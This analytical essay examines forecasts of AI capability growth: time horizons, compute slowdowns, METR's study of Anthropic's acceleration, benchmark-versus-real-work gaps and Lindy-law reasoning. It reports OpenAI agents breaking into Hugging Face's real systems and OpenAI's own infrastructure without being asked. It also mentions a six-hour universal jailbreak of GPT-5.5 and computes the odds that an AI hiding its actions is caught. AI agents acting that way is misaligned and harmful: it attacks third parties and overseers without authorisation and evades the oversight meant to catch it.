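Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family share their algorithms, so differences in their horizons should come from compute. On a plot of log horizon against log compute, the points lie close to straight lines with similar slopes over about four orders of magnitude. They estimate γ at 0.454, which means doubling the compute with the same algorithms lengthens the horizon by 37%. However, the lines flatten somewhat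 at the top. The evidence also comes from only two families, and most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, so they don't treat it as decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On these assumptions, compute growth stays on its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as a simple extension of the trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

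The delay is longer for harder milestones because they require more doublings at the slow pace. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months in 2028, a milestone two doublings away at that point comes 14 months late, and one eight doublings away comes almost five years late. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon, or two doublings behind. Those two doublings add about three years to the delay in the forecast, so each must take roughly two years on the slow path, compared with seven months today.

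The flattening at the top may mean that γ falls as AI models get bigger, which would make the delays longer. In a version of the model that allows for this, even the one-week horizon at 50% arrives seven years late instead of two.

### How the slowdown forecast could fail

The seven-year delay depends on horizons doubling every seven months. They have grown faster than that since 2024, and the slowdown can't delay milestones that AI has already passed. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours in the spring of 2026, it would reach a working month by the spring of 2027. If the 80% horizon is two doublings behind, it would get there in early 2028, just as the planned slowdown begins, and most of the seven-year delay would disappear. The slowdown would still delay later milestones, such as horizons of a year or more.

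The faster trend is also hard to explain with the model, in which horizons can double more quickly only if compute grows more quickly. Growth in the companies' compute doesn't seem to have sped up in 2024 as sharply as growth in the scores did. Reasoning training looks more like a change in *F*, the link between compute and the horizon, which the model holds fixed. OpenAI's spending projection is also more than a year old, and the company may well have replaced it.

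Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in algorithms depends on compute and not on the amount of research labour, so in their model AI systems that did the work of a million extra researchers would make no difference. This excludes the possibility that worries people most, a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and they say that their forecasts hold only until such a process begins.

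When human researchers are added to the model, in an appendix, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But this version assumes that staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, and doesn't cover the case where AI models themselves provide the labour.

### When AI research would sustain its own acceleration

The same equations can show when AI that helps with AI research sets off a process that keeps itself going. The appendix replaces *E* with a mixture of compute and labour, *E*^(1−α) × *L*^α, where α is the weight of labour. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

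*A*^(αλ−β)

When αλ is larger than β, every improvement speeds up the next one. When it is smaller, every improvement still helps, but growth keeps slowing down. It is convenient to write the condition with a single number:

*r* = α × (λ/β), and the feedback sustains itself if *r* > 1

A 1% gain in efficiency supplies enough extra research labour to produce a further gain of *r*%, which produces another *r*²%, and so on. If *r* is below 1, these gains add up to a finite total of 1/(1 − *r*)%.

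The appendix uses estimates for OpenAI by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put α at about 0.67 and λ/β at about 0.95. That makes *r* about 0.64, so on these numbers the feedback would fade, and an initial gain of 1% would level off at a total of 2.8%.

A modest change could push *r* past 1. Better algorithms make AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run, and if each doubling of efficiency tripled the effective research labour instead of doubling it, *r* would be almost exactly 1. The estimate could just as easily be too high, because the mixing formula lets labour replace chips without limit. Under that formula, a thousand times the labour counts as about a hundred times the research input, even if nobody can run a single extra experiment. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, extra labour adds far less, and the compute-only model is more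 accurate.

Even if *r* is below 1, progress could accelerate a lot, because compute keeps growing. Growth rates are easiest to add as natural logarithms, so 4.5-fold growth a year becomes 1.5 and 1.6-fold growth becomes 0.47. With human researchers, algorithms improve at 0.95 × (0.33 × 1.5 + 0.67 × 0.47), or 0.8 a year, and effective compute grows at 2.3. With AI researchers who run on the growing stock of chips, algorithms settle at 0.95 × 1.5 / (1 − 0.64), or 3.9, and effective compute grows at 5.4. Full automation would make progress about 2.4 times as fast, even though the feedback would be too weak to sustain itself. The faster pace would still be proportional to compute growth, so it would fall if the stock of chips grew more slowly.

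### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR has done the most detailed outside study so far of whether any of this is happening. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

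METR's figure of a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) is based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and compares the pace since October 2025 with the pace before. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released, as Infobae explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

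The confidence interval makes the result look firmer than it is. When METR varied its methods of analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1, well outside the interval, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's early scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR estimates a factor of about two compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

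METR guesses, with "significant uncertainty", that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but it thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

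Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold. If compute growth stays the same, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast. With a labour weight of 0.67, and if algorithmic progress rises in step with research input, AI would have to increase researchers' effective labour about fivefold. Available estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers fall both above and below this figure.

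- In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally faster.
- Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. He notes that others at METR disagree.

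People still do the most important work. METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, and Bot Mutiny reports its finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training on its own. So a factor of 1.9 looks high, given that the calculation above gave only 2.4 for full automation. Part of the speed-up may be a one-off that would fade if the amount of help stopped growing, or the estimates behind *r* may be too low.

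Outsiders can't check which of these is right because Anthropic removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures and the details of the bottlenecks, which are needed to calculate *r*. METR says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

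Some details of the process affect how far we should trust the result. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR still disagreed with Anthropic, finding that its public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

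METR also lists ways its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The estimate may be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or to reasons Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if automating more of the research speeds up progress further. The index has also sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

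### Do the other measurements contradict METR?

OpenAI's internal index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's public index, which has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. That is far short of a doubling, but Epoch's period includes the past year, so any recent speed-up has already raised its average. If the whole field became 1.4 times as fast in October 2025, as METR's estimate for all developers suggests, an average of 14 points a year over the two years would mean about 12 points a year before the change and 16.5 after, which is close to OpenAI's figure. A 1.9-fold change would mean about 10 before and 19 after.

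OpenAI's rate therefore fits METR's estimate for the field quite well, but it is unclear why Anthropic's own figure is so much higher. Anthropic's public scores give little support to the explanation that it started slowly and has been catching up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has an ECI of 130, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has 150. That is a gain of about 14 points a year, the same as the field. If Anthropic's index used the same scale, a 1.9-fold increase in this rate would mean about 27 points a year. Either its unreleased models are far ahead of its public ones, or its index, which may use different tests, exaggerates the change. Zvi argues that the unreleased models matter because, with public models alone, one could still claim that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump at Mythos.

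Another possible explanation for the acceleration is spending. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and companies also spend money on experiments, data, staff and running AI agents. This explanation can overlap with METR's view that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, because the same agents can count both as spending on inputs and as AI doing research. By OpenAI's figures, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay, or about $600,000 over a working year.

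The two descriptions lead to different forecasts. If the gain comes from buying more agent time, it depends on spending that rose 62% between September and October. At that rate, spending would grow more than 300-fold in a year. If the gain comes from each new model being a better researcher than the last, it can continue on a steadier budget. Todd raised a similar doubt about an earlier jump in scores on agentic tasks, which he thought might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that developers couldn't sustain. METR's finding on training compute only partly addresses his doubt, because it concerns the growth rate at one company rather than any single model.

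OpenAI's staff suggest a smaller effect than METR's. In a survey of 101 people in its research division, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents for three months. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as a full team without them, and labour has a weight of 0.67, the agents multiply research input by about 1.4. The answers also imply that 30% of the compute is worth as much as 40% of the staff, which puts the weight of labour nearer 0.4. In that case, the multiplier is only about 1.2, and *r* falls from 0.64 to 0.4. The answers were hypothetical and covered only three months, but the respondents know both the agents and the shortage of chips. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of research activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

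Most of these findings are compatible, because they cover different companies, periods and stages of model development. The main conflict is over how much the agents contribute. One finding is that they multiply the pace of progress at Anthropic by about 1.7, and another is that they multiply research input at OpenAI by perhaps 1.2 to 1.4. Even the higher figure doesn't show that *r* is above 1. Showing that would require measuring whether each round of improvement speeds up the next while compute growth stays the same, which a single change of pace in October 2025 cannot establish.

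## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that the best models in METR's November 2026 tests finished tasks that take a person about a working week. In October 2026, agents inside OpenAI failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Anyone forecasting when AI could run a research project or a cyberattack has to decide which result is the better guide, and whether performance on the two sets of tasks is improving at the same rate.

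### What the tests leave out

METR's 2025 paper lists five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. Nathan Witkin's essay in Transformer uses the list against the time horizon:

- A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves little room for judgement.
- The AI model never has to coordinate or compete with anyone.
- Few tasks call for careful use of a limited resource.
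- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The surroundings rarely change unless the model changes them.

METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors and rated every task that takes a person a minute or more. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result. The models date from early 2025 or before, when the best 50% horizon was about an hour, so the 30% figure is long out of date, but the difference in success rates between tidy and messy tasks may well persist.

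Workplaces add complications that METR's list covers only briefly. Lee notes that it can be unclear what needs doing, that goals shift during a project, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa adds that none of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth with a human. We therefore couldn't infer from a three-year time horizon whether an AI system could handle a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

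These omissions distort a growth forecast most if they inflate the scores of new models more than those of old ones, and there is some reason to suspect that they do. Reinforcement learning, which Newsroom America credits with the gains in coding and mathematics, works best when a program can check the answer, and automatically scored benchmarks need the same kind of task. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* notes that OpenAI openly targeted cybersecurity and machine learning, two of METR's main subjects, in its Codex models. If developers train mainly on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, scores will rise faster than ability at everything else, and the gap will widen with each new model.

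### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI's November report offers a way to check whether gains on tests carry over, because it covers tasks that researchers actually gave to agents. From March to October 2026, the overall share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, but results varied widely between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

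| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The table only partly matches what sceptics would expect, which is that agents do best where a program can check the result. Communication ranks near the top although it is hard to score automatically, and the lowest figure is for a kind of programming, although programming is where models do best on tests. For that kind of programming, familiarity with a large private codebase may matter more than whether the work is checkable. It may also be easier to count a weak memo as a success than broken code.

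For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts past sessions into successes and failures. The analysis left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, as well as data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Task lengths were estimates of how long a person would need, not timed attempts. Leaving out uncertain outcomes favours tasks with a clear result, so the data share some of the benchmarks' bias towards well-defined tasks.

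Agents also didn't always work alone on the tasks they completed successfully. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The November report describes its 46% as tasks that agents completed "on their own", and OpenAI updated its method between the two reports, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing serving code (25%). If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, overall success rises from 36% to 52%, even though the agents are no better at either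 kind of work.

A change in the kinds of work given to agents at OpenAI may have raised their measured success rate. In January, the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, researchers were using them notably more for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But researchers also hand over harder jobs once they trust the agents, which lowers the measured rate. OpenAI's published figures don't show which effect is larger.

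### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam makes the most detailed attempt to use these data against the benchmark trend in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He estimates how long a task can be before agents' success on real work inside an AI company falls below 80%. His estimate for OpenAI is about 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. For Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, it is about 9 minutes.

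Naam compares these figures with what the benchmarks imply, using the rule of thumb that five ECI points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the real-work figures. By the same standard, the curve in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied, so the gap is widening.

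Much of the 33-fold gap between 16 minutes and nine hours probably comes from timing people who know the code to different degrees. METR's testers were new to each project, and insiders can work many times faster. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to researchers who know the code. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of ten, which is about two-thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale and leaves a difference of about 3.3-fold.

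The nine-hour figure on the benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain, because nobody measured it. It comes from extending the ECI rule to newer models, and the longest 80% horizon Naam cites from METR is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. If the rule is off by five points, the gap doubles or halves.

Failures unrelated to a model's ability can greatly shorten its 80% horizon. Suppose a model's success follows METR's logistic curve with β equal to 1, but one request in ten fails whatever the model does, because the instructions are contradictory or a server is down. To reach 80% overall, the model has to succeed on 89% of the remaining requests, which halves its 80% horizon. If 15% of requests fail this way, the horizon falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, and if more than 20% do, the model has no 80% horizon at all. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect,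 and he says that uncertainty about its size doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

The gap may be larger than it appears, because researchers presumably give agents tasks they expect the agents to handle. If so, agents would succeed less often across all research tasks than on the ones they are given.

These differences could explain most of the 33-fold gap even if METR's trend is sound, but Naam is still right about the level of the horizon. Estimating when AI could replace OpenAI's researchers requires a horizon measured in those researchers' own hours. A nine-hour horizon measured in a newcomer's hours may equal less than one hour of an insider's time, and anyone who reads it as a full working day at an AI company greatly overestimates what the agents can do.

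### A delay or a slower trend?

A constant gap between test results and real work only delays a forecast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would lag the tests by 20 months if horizons double every four months, or by 35 months if they double every seven. A growing gap is a bigger problem for the forecast, because the benchmark's growth rate is then a poor guide to how fast practical ability is rising.

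OpenAI's headline figures allow a rough check. Agents succeeded more often in October on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than in March on tasks of two to four hours (23%). The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. Fitting METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, and treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives the following horizons.

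| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, somewhat more slowly than in METR's new tests, where Faisal reports a doubling every 3.6 months. The 80% horizon barely moved. Its October value happens to match Naam's adjusted figure, and its slow growth agrees with his finding for June to October. The same data therefore support either a trend close to METR's or a near standstill, depending on which horizon is used.

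The two rows differ because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which made the fitted curve shallower. Alexander Barry's re-analysis for METR found a similar effect when Opus 4.6 failed a few trivial tasks. At OpenAI, the cause could be a real lack of reliability, a steady share of requests that could not succeed, or a change in what researchers delegate. The 80% values are also far below the shortest task length in this fit, so they depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

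A forecast depends heavily on which row it uses. At their recent paces, the 50% horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours in the spring of 2029, after 6.2 more doublings, and the 80% horizon would reach it in about 2041, after 9.2. Seven months of data with a shifting mix of tasks can't support either date with much confidence, and they support Naam's conclusion of a much slower trend only if reliability is what matters.

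### What METR found outside its benchmark

METR has run its own checks on whether test scores carry over to real work. The best known is a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on issues from open-source projects they already knew. According to the conference site AI Engineer, METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI on each issue. In July 2025, METR reported that they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

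The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. It also measured how much AI helped people who were already expert in their own code, not what AI can do alone. But it still shows that users can be badly wrong about whether AI speeds them up. That matters when interpreting a poll in OpenAI's November report, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. The poll shows that researchers value the agents highly, but it doesn't measure how much the agents speed up their work.

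A second METR experiment suggests why passing tests might not save much time. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but when a person judged whether the projects could accept the code as it stood, none of it qualified. Some submissions lacked proper tests or documentation, and others needed tidying. An expert could still have finished many of them faster than by starting from scratch, so the code's true value lies somewhere between the two scores.

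METR tried to repeat the developer trial with newer tools, but the spread of AI made this harder. METR says on its research list that the second study suffers from selection effects and that it is redesigning the study. Developers who gain most from AI are the least willing to give it up for half of their tasks. If they decline to take part, or withhold the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will underestimate the benefit.

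For a third test, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, to make training 1% faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and looked for the budget at which humans and AI would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, which METR calls the expenditure horizon, the AI is better value.

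GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The longest expenditure horizon was $3,300, which buys 22 hours of human work at the $150 an hour that METR assumed. So the best models were competitive with about three days of human work on a real project that volunteers had already optimised heavily. That is much closer to the benchmark horizons than Naam's 16 minutes. The contest still shares one advantage with tests, which is that anyone can measure the result, in this case how long the training takes. The project's maintainer thought he could use about 70% of the AI-generated ideas in principle, but found many of them unoriginal.

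The November update by Kinniment and colleagues tested models on work that is harder to check. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Together with the continued exponential growth on checkable tasks, these results support the view that the curves describe some kinds of work much better than others. They don't yet show how fast models' judgement is improving, because measuring that requires several rounds of the same test.

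But scores from human judges have also risen in other fields. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark introduced in 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare each model's answer with a human's without knowing which is which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the win rate of OpenAI's models rose from roughly 10% to 35% in a year, and that Claude Opus 4.1 came close to human performance. Automatic scoring can't explain those gains. But GDPval gives the model all the background it needs at the start, and models appeared weaker in occupations where people build up an understanding of a client over time.

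### Where test abilities have appeared in practice

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of test results carrying over to real work. In the spring of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026). That July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI also found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training.

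Nobody had set up these systems as a test or asked the agents to attack them, so the break-in is a counterexample to the claim that models can hack only tidy, artificial targets. We can't infer from it how often such attacks would succeed, because failed attempts attract much less attention. It also doesn't confirm any particular doubling time.

In mathematics, models have gone from competition problems to research. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI announced in September that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. If the proof holds up, it is a far greater achievement than any benchmark score. However, mathematical research is unusually similar to the tests. A proof is self-contained, others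 can check it, and a failed attempt does little harm, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence of ability in work that depends on judgement or on other people.

Software lies somewhere in between. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* cites an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours, at a cost of $251, and built a software package that would have taken engineers 2 to 17 weeks. That wide range shows how uncertain such comparisons are, but even two weeks is far longer than the tasks OpenAI's agents reliably finish. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves its models, cutting the cost by 20%. But in OpenAI's table, agents do worst at this kind of programming, with a success rate of 25%.

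### When one success is enough

A low success rate and a large saving are compatible because a company can discard the failures and keep the one improvement that works. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At a success rate of 25% per attempt, ten attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. At 1%, it takes 300 attempts to reach a 95% chance. The average success rate can therefore be a poor measure of the danger from an attacker who can recognise success and loses little by failing.

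Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that a model's attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike, so the formula overstates the benefit of repeating a task. If a model can break into a quarter of all networks and never into the rest, ten attempts on one secure network will all fail. But an attacker who will accept any network can try ten different ones, and again has a 94% chance of getting into at least one.

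Retries also help within a long task. An agent that succeeds at each of 32 steps 95% of the time completes all of them only 19% of the time. If it can notice a failure and repeat the step once, with the same chance of success, it completes all of them 92% of the time. It therefore matters whether real targets allow recovery from mistakes as readily as METR's tasks do, since a network that locks out an intruder after the first mistake leaves no chance to retry.

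Safeguards have the opposite problem, since they must withstand every attempt. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's misuse safeguards, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's refusals across many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

Reliability matters more for other dangers. Marcus's objection to the 50% bar is strong against forecasts of AI systems running companies or laboratories without supervision, where undetected errors accumulate. It also applies to an AI system that has to hide what it is doing. If each action carries a 1% chance of a mistake that gives the system away, it has a 95% chance of making at least one such mistake in 300 actions.

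## Is scepticism a neutral starting point?

OpenAI's agents still fail at most longer research tasks, and METR has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. These gaps leave room for very different expectations, but anyone judging AI risk still has to believe something. Scott Alexander thinks sceptics need to argue for their position too, though many of them treat doubt as needing no defence and expect only those who extrapolate trends to prove their case.

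In this dispute, "burden of proof" covers two questions: what a person should expect when the evidence is inconclusive, and how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what people may do. Alexander addresses the first. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who make one of the strongest cases against risk forecasts, mostly address the second, so their answers conflict with his less than they seem to.

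### A model or Lindy's law

Alexander's May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten argues that anyone who predicts that the trend in AI capabilities will stop must either offer a model of how AI improves or accept Lindy's law and expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. Anyone who offers a model should be able to say how fast data centres and algorithms will improve, and where existing models, such as the AI Futures Project's, went wrong.

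He illustrates the law with a geyser. If a visitor reads on a sign that it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have had to arrive just before the end of that long wait. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely.

Alexander uses the same reasoning to get his 22% chance that the AI trend ends within two years. Suppose we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, so the share of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seven-year-old trend will end within two more years only if that share is above 7/9, which has a 2/9, or 22%, chance. The formula *s*/(*s* + *t*), which statisticians call a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, follows from this assumption. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what the assumption means for AI.

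The dilemma works against someone who predicts that the trend will stop, but not against someone who makes no prediction. It also leaves out the middle ground, where most forecasters are. They know roughly how long money and electricity can keep up, but not whether researchers will find another advance as large as reasoning models.

### Gott at the Berlin Wall

The argument from a random moment goes back to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. As Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning*, he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. He had no reason to think he had come at a special time, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's life. If he was, the Wall would last at least another third of its current age (two years and eight months) and at most another three times that age (24 years). It came down 20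 years after his visit.

*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993) gives a general rule for estimating how much longer something will last. The Copernican principle is the idea that our position in the universe is probably not special. Under the rule, there is a 95% chance that a thing will last for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it already has. A seven-year AI trend would therefore continue for between about two months and 273 years, a range compatible with almost every position in the debate.

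Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, applied the rule to the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his *Nature* paper appeared. It was right in 94.55% of the decided cases, close to the expected 95%. But a well-calibrated forecast can still be too vague to use. For Bill Clinton, the rule gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Gott used the constitution and the history of earlier presidents to narrow this to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left after 2,795.

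Gott also says that nobody should use the rule at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. The timing of people's attention to AI may not be random either. METR published its chart in 2025, when AI models had become capable enough for it to attract attention, and people write essays about when a curve will bend while it is climbing steeply. The rule underestimates how long a trend has left if people tend to notice trends early, and overestimates it if they notice them only near the peak.

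### What Gott's critics object to

The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's reasoning holds only while the age of the thing is unknown. Half of all living dogs are in the first half of their lives, but a particular 12-year-old dog doesn't have a 50% chance of reaching 24. Once we know the age, the forecast depends on what we already believed about total lifespans, after ruling out any shorter than that age. Caves found six dogs over ten in his department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. All six had died by 2008, but Gott had declined the bets, saying that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole group.

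Caves shows that Gott's rule follows from one particular starting belief, in which the probability of a total lifespan *T* is proportional to 1/*T*². This belief has no built-in time scale, so it suits only things for which we can't identify one. We can identify several for AI, such as the years it takes to build power stations and the point around 2028 when OpenAI's planned growth in computing power slows. On Caves's account, Alexander's 22% is therefore only a provisional estimate for someone who hasn't looked at these facts.

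In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland reply that Gott never meant the rule for cases where we have such information. They think some details of his argument fail, but they defend its core claim that in many circumstances a greater age makes a longer future more likely. This weaker claim still supports Alexander, because it gives a reason to expect the slower growth in AI capabilities since 2019 to last longer than the faster growth since 2024.

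*Against the Copernicans* (Weatherson 2007) shows that the rule can contradict itself. Suppose one play has run for seven weeks and another for two. The rule gives the older play a 78% chance of running for two more weeks and the newer one 50%. But the two plays have been running together for two weeks, so the rule also gives a 50% chance that both will run for two more. These probabilities are consistent only if the older play is certain to survive whenever the newer one does, which is absurd for two unrelated shows.

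The same problem arises with AI. Suppose the capability trend depends on growth in computing power, better algorithms and willing investors, and each has lasted seven years. The rule gives the trend a 78% chance of lasting two more years if we apply it to the trend as a whole, but only 47% (0.78³) if we apply it to each of the three separately and treat them as independent. The rule gives no reason to prefer either calculation.

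### How far the 22% can move

Toby Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) derives the law without a random visitor. Suppose a process has a constant yearly chance of ending, but we don't know how large it is. Each year the process survives makes the larger values less likely, so we should expect it to last longer. If we initially consider all values up to some maximum equally likely, the long-run result is the same Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.

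Other assumptions give other exponents. With an exponent of 1, the *median* remaining life equals the age, while the mean is infinite. With an exponent of 2, the *mean* remaining life equals the age. Alexander says that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it already has, which literally describes an exponent of 2, but he calculates with 1. The exponent is one half if a process's robustness drifts up and down at random and the process ends when its robustness gets too low. The table shows the chance that the AI trend changes within two years under each assumption.

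| Start of the trend | Exponent ½ | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (nine years) | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2019 (seven years) | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| Mid-2024 (two and a half years) | 25% | 44% | 69% |

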